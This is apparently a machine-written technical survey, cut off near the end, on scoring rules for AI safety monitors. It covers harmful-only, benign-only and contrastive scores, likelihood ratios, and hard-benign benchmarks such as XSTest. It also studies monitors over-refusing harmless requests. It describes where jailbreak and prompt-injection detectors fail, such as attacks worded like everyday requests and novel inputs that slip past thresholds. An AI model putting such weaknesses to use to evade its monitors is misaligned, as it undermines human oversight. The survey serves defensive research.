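# Scoring harm on its own or against a benign counterpart in AI safety monitors

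## What a safety monitor decides and how it is scored

A safety monitor runs alongside a large language model, scores each prompt, response or conversation for harm, and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which studies models that refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word, gives the example of two questions: how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The wording is nearly the same, but the first is a routine question about stopping a program that has hung. Monitors are prone to the same fault as these models. If the score measures only how near an input lies to known harmful requests, both questions score high. If it instead measures how much nearer the input lies to harmful requests than to harmless look-alikes, the Python question should score low.

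### From input to action

Safety monitors differ in what they read, and the simplest read only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind, built to catch requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. But the prompt alone doesn't always determine whether an exchange is harmful. In the BeaverTails dataset, the same question can be harmful with one answer and safe with another. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) uses BeaverTails as one of the datasets for testing its detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

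The response alone can mislead as well, because a user can ask for the answer in code words that look innocent without the prompt. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced separate prompt and response classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers then found about half as many serious bypasses per attempt, though the comparison rests on two bypasses against thirteen. Harm can also build up over a conversation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, harmful goals first in a single request and then in stages over several turns. The harm score rose from just under 10% to 86%.

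A monitor can also skip the text and read the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. A probe, which is a small and usually linear classifier, turns those numbers into a score at almost no extra cost, since the model has computed them anyway. Kramár and colleagues write the decision in one line: flag the input if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X holds the activations, f reduces them to a single number, b is a constant, σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Monitors that read text have the same form with a different f.

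The choice of τ is partly a policy decision. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so the monitor would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic. Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked many requests it knew were probably harmless.

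How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the monitor fires. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when Fable 5's biology monitor fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The monitor of Guo and colleagues can ask about the user's intentions or steer the answer before refusing. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. The user need not notice this, whereas a monitor that blocked 10% of traffic outright would be unusable.

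### Counting the errors

Suppose someone tests a monitor on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs and sorts them by score. The counts here are invented.

| Score | Harmful inputs | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 20 | 150 |
| below 0.4 | 10 | 800 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor flags 70 of the 100 harmful inputs, so its true-positive rate (TPR) is 70%. It also flags 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the TPR to 90% and the FPR to 20%.

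AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The table yields 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. The harmful input scores higher in 90,400 of them, counting a tie within a band as half, so the AUROC is about 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1.

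Most of the thresholds that go into that average are ones no operator would use. TPR at 1% FPR is closer to how a deployed monitor performs. It is the share of harmful inputs the monitor catches when the threshold allows one false alarm per hundred harmless inputs. Here that requires a threshold of 0.9, at which the monitor catches 40% of the harmful inputs. Some researchers instead report the FPR at 95% TPR, which in this table would be above 20%.

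An operator cannot work out how many of the flagged inputs are harmful from these two rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if the monitor is well calibrated. The count of false positives also depends on how "harmless" is defined. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. On that reading, a harmless request that the company blocks on purpose does not count as an error, though the person who sent it would consider it one.

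### Harmful-only, benign-only and contrastive scores

An absolute score measures an input against one class of examples. If that class is the harmful one, it is a harmful-only score. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, supply a clean example. They stored 13,811 known jailbreak prompts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. For each new prompt their detector finds the most similar stored one:

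s(x) = max over c in C of f(x)·c

Here f(x) is the embedding of the new prompt, C is the stored set, and the product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The detector blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches the threshold. The score uses no harmless examples, though the researchers used them to set the threshold. On English prompts from the dataset that supplied the stored ones, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 and a TPR of 25.6% at 1% FPR, so the gap in the invented table is not unusual.

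A benign-only score, usually called one-class detection or anomaly detection, reverses this and measures distance from known harmless examples. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, collected about 40,000 safe prompts and measured how each new input sits among its nearest neighbours in that collection. They fitted a statistical model to those measurements for safe text only, and inputs that are improbable under this model get a high score. Nobody has to foresee the next attack, but Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that one-class designs tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones.

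A contrastive score uses both classes. Qiu and Li group the harmful examples into clusters, do the same with the harmless ones, and keep the centre of each cluster as a "prototype". For a new input they take the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest benign prototype, d_b, and compute

p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

The constant T controls how sharply the score changes with the distances. Dividing through by the numerator shows that p depends on the distances only through their difference, d_b − d_h. The ideal such comparison is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an input is among harmful inputs than among harmless ones.

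Another example with invented numbers illustrates where the three scores disagree. The harmful-only rule flags anything within 0.35 of a harmful example, the benign-only rule flags anything more than 0.35 from every harmless example, and the contrastive rule flags anything closer to a harmful example than to a harmless one.

| Input | d_h | d_b | Harmful-only | Benign-only | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
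| How to kill a Python process | 0.30 | 0.10 | flag | pass | pass |
| How to kill a person | 0.10 | 0.40 | flag | flag | flag |
| A harmless poem in a rare dialect | 0.80 | 0.70 | pass | flag | pass |
| A new kind of attack | 0.80 | 0.75 | pass | flag | pass |

The contrastive rule classifies the matched pair correctly but misses the new attack. The benign-only rule catches the attack but also flags the poem. The distances do not separate the attack from the poem, so none of these rules can.

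### Four places where contrast can enter

Researchers use the word "contrastive" for several things, and a monitor can have any of them without the rest.

Qiu and Li's formula includes contrast in the score at run time, and Hua and colleagues use "contrastive score" in the same sense. Contrast can also be in the training data, when some of the harmless examples a classifier learns from resemble the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues train their probes on such "hard negatives", but the probes' score at run time uses no stored examples.

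Contrast in the training loss, the quantity that training drives down, shapes the embedding itself. Qiu and Li take pairs of texts and minimise

log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)])

where s_p is the similarity of a pair from the same class, s_n is the similarity of a mixed pair (one harmful text, one harmless), λ is a scale factor, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two kinds of pair. The loss shrinks as same-class pairs become more alike than mixed ones. "Contrastive training" can also mean something quite different. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, use it for training in which one and the same prompt appears once with a helpful answer and once with a refusal, so that a model learns to obey an internal switch between the two. No harmless look-alike takes part.

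Finally, the contrast can be in the test set, as when Röttger and colleagues put the two "kill" prompts side by side. Such a test works on any monitor, including a harmful-only one.

Results are easier to interpret when the effect of training is separated from the effect of the run-time rule. Qiu and Li gained 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points of accuracy across four benchmarks by adding the contrastive loss while keeping their run-time rule fixed. When they kept the trained embedding and replaced the prototype rule with an ordinary linear classifier, the AUROC changed by at most 0.017. Most of the benefit in their work therefore came from the training, and very little came from explicitly comparing distances.

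The second result is less surprising than it looks, because a linear classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples is already weakly contrastive. Its score rises with whatever distinguishes the two sets. If the harmless set consists of recipes and homework, the word "kill" is strong evidence of harm and the Python question scores high. If enough questions about stopping programs are added to that set, the word raises the score much less. The choice of harmless examples in a monitor's benign reference, the set it is compared against, therefore matters more than whether the monitor uses contrast at all. It also matters whether those examples are benign counterparts, matched one by one to harmful examples, or just a sample of general traffic.

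A two-class monitor can still perform badly. Feng and colleagues trained a safety classifier inside a small Llama model on a balanced set of safe and unsafe prompts. The resulting model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it helped with only about 32% of the safe ones, down from 94.8% for the original model.

"Relative harm" sometimes also refers to a comparison of what a person can do with the model and without it, which is separate from whether one input resembles another. For example, Guo and colleagues keep a scenario only if the harmful result needs more help than a web search provides, and Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks includes how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools allow.

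### Test sets of hard benign inputs

A monitor's false-positive rate depends on which harmless inputs it is tested on. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, which refused on average fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But on XSTest, the same defences refused 8 and 16 percentage points more than the undefended model. Kramár and colleagues report separate false-positive rates for everyday harmless inputs, hard negatives and long stretches of random traffic.

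Three public collections of hard benign inputs, which are harmless but resemble harmful inputs and so tend to set monitors off, come up often. Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 safe prompts of XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, some a figure of speech, and some a violent verb with an innocent target, such as weeds in a garden. They then made minimal edits to turn these into 200 unsafe prompts (in four of the types, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones). When the set was new, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. The set has since become less challenging, and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) already found that Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of it properly.

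Cui and colleagues generated OR-Bench automatically to make it large and difficult. A lightly restricted model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each prompt into five versions meant to sound alarming but be harmless. Three other language models voted on whether each version was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts, a set of about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that accept everything. In a check against expert labels, the voting models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that just under 2% of the accepted prompts are toxic. The share may well be higher in the hard set, since a prompt that several models refuse is more likely to deserve refusal.

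For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) collected 100 harmful requests and wrote a harmless request on the same topic for each. For example, they paired a request for a business plan for a fake charity that pockets its donations with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. They concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that AI providers might disagree about them.

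The two hand-made sets, XSTest and JailbreakBench, differ in how the harmful and benign prompts in a pair resemble each other, so they expose different errors. XSTest pairs mostly share words and differ in subject, so a monitor that recognises subjects well can pass without detecting intent. JailbreakBench pairs share the subject, so the same monitor would flag both prompts.

Neither set is large enough to measure the error rates that operators care about. A single false alarm on JailbreakBench's harmless half gives an FPR of 1%, and one on XSTest gives 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, and measuring a rate that low requires a large sample of ordinary use.

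## Choosing the scoring rule: one class, two classes or a matched pair

For a monitor that may flag only a fixed share of harmless inputs, statisticians have known the best possible score since 1933. It is the likelihood ratio, which for an input x is

Λ(x) = p(x|harmful) / p(x|benign)

This seems to favour contrastive scores, but the formula does not define "benign". The term can cover everything ordinary users send, or only the requests that resemble harmful ones. Depending on the definition, the score can rank the same two prompts in opposite orders.

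### The best score at a fixed false-positive rate

This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They drew a cloud of dots for the observations expected if a hypothesis is true, and clouds of circles and crosses for those expected under two alternatives. They then marked four regions of different shapes, each containing the same number of dots. Rejecting the hypothesis whenever an observation falls in the chosen region gives the same number of false alarms for all four, so the choice between them depends on how many circles or crosses each contains. For a monitor, the dots are harmless inputs and the region is everything it flags. The task is to find the region that contains the most harmful inputs among all those with a given FPR, such as 1%.

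By the lemma, this region consists of all inputs whose ratio Λ(x) exceeds some constant k, with k set so that the FPR is 1%. To prove this, let R be that region and S any other region with the same FPR. Inputs in both regions count equally for both, so they can be set aside. The rest of R and the rest of S contain the same share e of the harmless inputs. Since every input in R has a ratio above k, the rest of R contains at least a share k·e of the harmful inputs. The rest of S lies outside R, where the ratio is at most k, so it contains at most k·e. R therefore catches at least as many harmful inputs as S. At a fixed FPR, the best region is made up of the inputs that add the most detection per false alarm, which is what the ratio measures.

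Because the likelihood ratio Λ gives the highest true positive rate at every FPR, no other score can have a higher AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Neither taking the logarithm nor changing the base rate α affects the order of the inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) gives the probability that x belongs to the class of interest as 1/(1 + (1 − α)/(αΛ)), which rises with Λ whatever α is.

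The guarantee holds only for one fully specified harmful distribution against one fully specified benign one. Neyman and Pearson stated that several alternatives may have no common best test. In one of their examples, the best way to detect that a population's average is higher than supposed is to look for a high sample average, but if the true average may also be lower, no single test is best for both cases. A monitor faces several possible distributions for both harmful and benign traffic, because attackers change their methods and a hospital's harmless traffic differs from a school's. Nobody knows either distribution exactly, so real scores only approximate the ratio. Hua and colleagues, for instance, justify their contrastive score by the lemma but compute it from distances to stored examples.

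### What a harmful-only score assumes

A harmful-only density score flags x when p(x|harmful) exceeds a threshold. This ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio p(x|harmful)/p(x|harmless) would if p(x|harmless) were the same for every input, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. It would be the best rule if harmless inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs, with questions about Python processes no more common than questions about anything else.

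Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the connection exact. They had the benign-only case in mind, where the data describe normal behaviour and the detector flags the rest, but the algebra is the same if the data are harmful prompts. Let h(x) be the density of the data relative to some reference distribution μ. Mix the data with samples drawn from μ so that a fraction s of the mixture is data. The probability that an input x from this mixture belongs to the data is

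P(data | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

If s = 1/(1 + ρ), this probability exceeds one half exactly where h(x) exceeds ρ. Thresholding a density is therefore the same task as training a classifier to tell the data from samples of μ. Steinwart and colleagues point out that several popular density estimates, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour methods, take μ to be uniform without the user choosing it. So a harmful-only detector acts as a classifier trained on harmful prompts against points drawn uniformly at random from the embedding space.

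If μ in the same formula is the distribution of harmless inputs, h is the likelihood ratio, and a good two-class classifier can approximate it without estimating a density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this approach on images, with proxy data in place of the class that can't be sampled. The ratio that a two-class classifier learns depends on the composition of the harmless training set.

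A flat reference is not a neutral choice, even for someone who knows nothing about harmless traffic, because it depends on the coordinates used to represent the prompts. A density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching one part of the space lowers the density there without changing the inputs or their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of coordinates can give the points any chosen density values. Even a perfect model of p(x|harmful) could therefore rank prompts in almost any order, depending on the representation.

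Stretching the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. This matters for monitors because an embedding is a choice of coordinates, usually made while training a model for some other purpose, and a density that is flat in one embedding may not be flat in another. The cancellation is exact only for the true densities. Ratios estimated from a few thousand examples still vary with the embedding because of estimation error, which is a less fundamental problem.

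Le Lan and Dinh conclude that the designer must choose the background distribution explicitly. For text, *FLatS* (2023) replaces the flat reference with a public corpus such as Wikipedia. That is better than random points, but most chatbot messages aren't written like encyclopedia articles.

### The same repair in another field

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike those a model was trained on, ran into the same fault. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on DNA from ten classes of bacteria to predict each letter from the ones before it. They then used the probability it assigned to a whole sequence to judge whether the sequence came from a known class. The AUROC for detecting bacteria discovered later was only 0.626, because the probability depended heavily on the share of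 the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor guide to whether the class is known. The method did worse on images. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing, largely because digit images contain more blank pixels, and the AUROC was 0.089, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their repair was to train a second, "background" model on the same data after replacing some of the letters or pixel values at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. This damages the meaningful patterns but leaves much of the overall composition in place. Suppose an input consists of a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S that are independent of each other. With p for the original model and p₀ for the background model,

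log p(x)/p₀(x) = log p(x_B)/p₀(x_B) + log p(x_S)/p₀(x_S)

The first term is close to zero if both models describe the background equally well. The AUROC rose to 0.755 on the DNA and 0.994 on the images. The share of G and C distorts the scores here, as topic does in a safety monitor. The scrambled sequences serve as rough counterparts because they have a similar composition but lack the patterns that matter.

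A classifier trained to tell intact inputs from scrambled ones should in theory learn the same ratio, but it reached only 0.635 on the DNA and 0.455 on the images. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned features useful for spotting the scrambling but not for detecting new classes. A monitor trained against machine-written counterparts could fail in the same way if the counterparts have a recognisable style.

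Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the idea to distances. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input z lies from the centre of a class, in units of how much the class varies in each direction. In its squared form it is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

where μ_k is the mean of class k and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread. The formula adds up deviations in every direction, including those that have nothing to do with the question. In 256 dimensions, a typical member of a class lies about 16 units from its own centre, give or take 0.7. An input that is 3 units off in one direction, which would be glaring on that axis alone, lies at about 16.3 and disappears in the noise.

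The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to one broad Gaussian fitted to all the training data with the class labels ignored:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)

Subtracting one term from the other cancels the directions in which the class looks like everything else, because they contribute about equally to both. For Gaussians, this difference is a log likelihood ratio, up to a constant and a factor of −2. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100% in a simulation where the outliers differed in only one dimension. With an off-the-shelf language model, it raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0% on a benchmark for detecting user requests outside a system's range.

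Most of these gains vanished once the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model on the task. On the same benchmark, the plain distance then scored 97.9% and the relative distance 97.6%, though on DNA the relative distance stayed well ahead, at 72.0% against 55.9%. The likely reason is that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant directions from the representation. This fits Qiu and Li's finding that the run-time rule mattered little for jailbreaks after contrastive training. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found that, without such training, the plain distance is poor at detecting outliers close to the training data.

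This subtraction can only do so much, because its reference comes from the same training data as the classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested what happens when a detector can use the outliers to choose its directions. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made detection of other sets worse. Nobody can tell which directions are irrelevant without knowing what the data will be compared with. Designers of safety monitors have an advantage over most people in this field because they usually have examples of both classes.

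### Two prompts and three references

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reference matters. Each input has two coordinates, topic and intent. Topic runs from 0 for everyday matters to 3 for dangerous ones, and intent is negative for harmless and positive for harmful. Each group of inputs forms a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in both directions. Harmful inputs centre on (3, 1), their benign counterparts on (3, −1) and general benign traffic on (0, −1).

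Prompt A, at (3, −0.5), is a harmless question on a dangerous topic, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is toxic. Prompt B, at (0.5, 1.5), is an unusual harmful request worded like an everyday errand. With clouds of this shape, the log ratio is (d_b² − d_h²)/2, where d_h is the distance to the harmful centre and d_b is the distance to the benign one.

| | Prompt A (harmless) | Prompt B (harmful) |
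|---|---|---|
| Distance to harmful centre | 1.5 | 2.55 |
| Distance to general benign centre | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| Distance to counterpart centre | 0.5 | 3.54 |
| Log ratio against general traffic | 3.5 | 0 |
| Log ratio against counterparts | −1 | 3 |

The harmful-only score ranks the nurse (A) above the attacker because A is closer to the harmful centre. Adding a benign class drawn from general traffic still leaves A well ahead. Only the comparison with benign counterparts correctly ranks the attacker above the nurse.

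The log ratio against general traffic is 3t + 2i − 4.5, where t is topic and i is intent, so topic adds 9 points to A's score and only 1.5 to B's. The log ratio against counterparts is 2i, because harmful inputs and counterparts have the same distribution of topics and the topic term cancels. In this example, a team that trains a two-class monitor on attacks and a random sample of chat logs has built the monitor that scores A at 3.5.

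### The case against matching

If the aim is to raise as few false alarms as possible over all traffic, the lemma requires p(x|benign) to describe all harmless traffic in its real proportions. Matched counterparts are therefore not always the right benign reference.

Suppose that 99% of harmless traffic is general and 1% consists of counterparts. The ratio that minimises total false alarms for a given detection rate is then

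Λ(x) = p(x|harmful) / (0.99·p(x|general) + 0.01·p(x|counterpart))

Its logarithm is about 2.86 for A and 0.01 for B. The optimal score again puts the harmless prompt far above the harmful one. This ranking is justified because harmless questions on dangerous topics are rare in this traffic, while harmful requests are mostly on dangerous topics, so topic is evidence of harm. Matching discards that evidence. B is also unusual, since only about 4% of harmful inputs lie as far from the harmful centre. Missing B may be an acceptable trade-off for catching the other 96% more efficiently.

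The table below uses the same clouds to show the size of the trade-off. The thresholds in the second and third columns are set so that the monitor flags 1% of all harmless traffic, and those in the last column so that it flags 1% of counterparts.

| Score | Harmful inputs caught at 1% of all harmless traffic | Counterparts flagged at that threshold | Harmful inputs caught at 1% of counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
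| Harmful-only | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Ratio to general traffic | 85% | 48% | 11% |
| Ratio to counterparts | 37% | 1% | 37% |
| Ratio to the 99:1 mixture | 86% | 35% | 30% |

The matched ratio is the worst of the four scores when measured over all traffic, well behind even the harmful-only score, but the best when measured over benign counterparts alone, where the harmful-only score is nearly useless. The best score on a benchmark of hard benign inputs, such as XSTest, can therefore differ from the best score on a sample of production traffic, even if both measurements are correct.

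Choosing which count to use is partly a question of fairness. Under the mixture ratio, about 35% of all false alarms fall on the 1% of harmless inputs that are counterparts. These come from nurses, security researchers, crime novelists and worried parents, and the monitor would block more than a third of their questions on the topic. An operator might instead require that no group of harmless users has more than 1% of its inputs flagged. In this example, the matched ratio is then the best rule. By the lemma, no rule that flags at most 1% of counterparts can catch more than the 37% of harmful inputs that the matched ratio catches, and the matched ratio also flags only 1% of general traffic. This holds whatever the proportions of inputs are, so the matched ratio, unlike the mixture ratio, needs no adjustment when a new customer such as a hospital changes them.

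The mixture does better in the last column than its treatment of A and B suggests. Where the topic is dangerous enough, general traffic is so rare that the counterpart term dominates the denominator, and the score depends almost entirely on intent. With a stricter threshold, the mixture catches 30% of harmful inputs, not far below the optimum of 37%, while flagging 1% of counterparts. This is a reason to include both counterparts and general traffic in the reference. But a random sample of 10,000 harmless inputs would contain only about 100 counterparts, too few to learn much from, so a designer would have to collect more and correct for their extra weight.

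A monitor with two stages can also use a different reference in each. If the first stage scores against general traffic and passes on 1% of it, but also passes on 57% of the benign counterparts, the counterparts' share of the harmless inputs rises from 1% to about 36%. The second stage therefore receives a different population, and the right reference for it is much closer to the matched counterparts. A cascade like that of Cunningham and colleagues is a natural place to use both comparisons, one in each stage.

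### Inputs far from both classes

No ratio measures whether an input resembles either class. An input at (30, 1.5), which might be a corrupted file or a message in an invented code, lies about 27 units from both the harmful centre and the counterpart centre. Its log ratio against counterparts is still 3, the same as prompt B's, which would translate to a 95% chance of harm if the classes were equal in size. Its log ratio against general traffic is 88.5, whereas an input right at the harmful centre scores only 6.5. An equally strange input at (−30, 1.5) scores −91.5 against general traffic, which makes it look safer than any recipe. These scores come from extending two bell curves into a region with no data.

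Trained classifiers have the same weakness. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may classify an airplane as a dog with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates dogs from cats. Training did not require the model to learn what distinguishes both animals from everything else. Similarly, Hua and colleagues' theoretical bound on the error of their contrastive score covers only inputs near a known harmful cluster.

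The usual remedy is a second test of whether the input resembles anything known. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that may decline to answer and separates two reasons for declining. Ambiguity rejection applies when an input falls where the classes overlap, and novelty rejection when it lies far from the training data. A ratio near 1 can reveal ambiguity but not novelty, because dividing one density by the other discards how small both were. The second test has to supply that information, for example by flagging any input whose distance to the nearest known class exceeds a radius r.

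In the example, this lowers detection only slightly. The share of a cloud that lies more than r from its own centre is exp(−r²/2), so a radius of 3.72 flags at most 0.1% of harmless inputs and still easily catches the input at (30, 1.5). If the total false-positive budget is 1%, that leaves 0.9% for the ratio test, which lowers the matched ratio's detection of ordinary harmful inputs from 37.2% to 35.7%.

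In real traffic, however, new harmless inputs keep arriving from outside the old clouds. If 2% of next month's harmless messages come from a new source beyond the radius, the second test flags all of them and the total FPR rises from 1% to about 3%. Hua and colleagues measured this effect on JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct harmless image-and-text prompts and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. Its AUROC was 0.91 with familiar kinds of harmless input, but fell to 0.71 when they added medical images and text-only instructions that it had not seen in training. The harmless medical questions had an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.158 for attacks and 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs.

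The second test can also miss the inputs it is meant to find. Li and colleagues trained an image model on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the model had never needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. An attack that imitates ordinary requests would pass for the same reason. Using a different distance measure does not fix this in general. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat random guessing without some assumption about what the outliers look like. Choosing a radius therefore assumes that dangerous novelties lie far from known inputs and that few harmless ones do.

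*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the trade-off between the rejection rate and the error rate on accepted inputs. For a monitor, a novelty flag means only that the ratio is unreliable for that input, which is a weak reason to refuse a request but a good reason to pass it to a second-stage classifier.

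## Detectors that compare inputs with stored examples

Detectors that score inputs by their distance to stored examples are well suited to comparing scoring rules, because a researcher can store harmful examples, harmless ones or both while keeping the embedding fixed. Few researchers have done this. Of the detectors below, only JailDAM has a one-class and a two-class version that the same team tested on the same data, and its one class is the harmless one. None of these experiments compares a harmful-only score with a contrastive score while keeping everything else equal, so the evidence on harmful-only scoring comes from how one harmful-only detector behaves on different test sets.

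### The nearest known attack

The codebook detector of Alanova and colleagues scores each prompt by its cosine similarity to the closest of 13,811 stored jailbreaks. The researchers started from 15,237 unsafe entries in a public dataset of prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the ones a model already has. They removed duplicates and damaged entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two existing safety classifiers also labelled it unsafe. The stored prompts are all in English, but the embedding model places translations near their originals, so the detector can also catch attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

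The detector's performance on English prompts varied greatly across four test sets. The last column gives the similarity threshold that kept the false positive rate at or near 1%.

| Test set | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the codebook's own source | 0.829 | 25.6% | 0.79 |
| Templated prompt injections from another source | 0.993 | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% | 0.79 |
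| Aegis 2.0, a varied set of unsafe content | 0.615 | 3.3% | 0.78 |

The JailbreakBench figures are uncertain because elsewhere in the same paper the AUROC for what appears to be the same setting is 0.719, and the 1% FPR comes from a single false alarm. Even the higher AUROC is far below 0.993.

Alanova and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of the harmful prompts. Templated attacks repeat a few formulas, so a new one usually has a close match in the codebook, but a plainly worded harmful request may have none. JailbreakBench is also difficult because each of its harmless requests shares a topic with a harmful one, and similarity to an attack depends partly on topic. The experiment cannot separate these two causes on JailbreakBench, but the detector did just as badly on Aegis, which has no matched pairs, so variety alone may be enough to make the detector fail.

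The threshold column shows that similar thresholds on a harmful-only score can produce very different false positive rates. A threshold of 0.60 flagged fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in the templated set, while a threshold of 0.62 flagged 29% of those in Aegis. A harmful-only score does not measure how close the harmless inputs in a stream of traffic come to the stored attacks, so the same similarity can be strong evidence of an attack in one stream and weak evidence in another.

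Adding more attacks to the codebook does not solve the problem. Expanding it from a random quarter of the stored attacks to the full set raised the detection rate for harmful English prompts in the first test set from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on harmless ones from 63.2% to 80.1%. At a fixed threshold, neither rate can fall as the codebook grows, because the score is a maximum over the stored attacks. An operator could raise the threshold to compensate, so the experiment doesn't prove that a small codebook is better. But a team that keeps adding new attacks without raising the threshold will get more false alarms.

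The filter also appears to work much better in the end-to-end tests than in the table. On the codebook's own source, it reduced successful jailbreaks against three language models by 96.2% on average, but that can't have been at an FPR of 1%. For one set of Russian translations sent to the model Qwen3-4B, five attacks succeeded after filtering, which was 62.5% of the harmful prompts that got through. The filter therefore let through only eight of the 500 harmful prompts and blocked the other 98%, whereas at 1% FPR it catches 22% of these translations. The 96.2% must come from a much lower threshold, which would also cause many more false alarms.

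### Distance from safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues store only safe prompts. Their detector, T3, describes each new input y by its position among the stored prompts x₁ to x_m, using two counts:

density(y) = (number of stored prompts x_i for which y lies in B(x_i)) / (k·m)

recall(y) = (number of stored prompts x_i that lie in B(y)) / m

B(x_i) is a ball around a stored prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored prompts, and B(y) is a ball around the new input, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other inputs under test. Two more features record only whether each count is above zero. T3 computes these four numbers in three embeddings, fits a statistical model to the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts, and gives a high score to inputs that are improbable under that model. The results below are for the version with a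 one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples.

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and a reported false positive rate of 2.0% at a 95% true positive rate. DuoGuard, a classifier trained specifically for safety, had a reported false positive rate of 75.2%.

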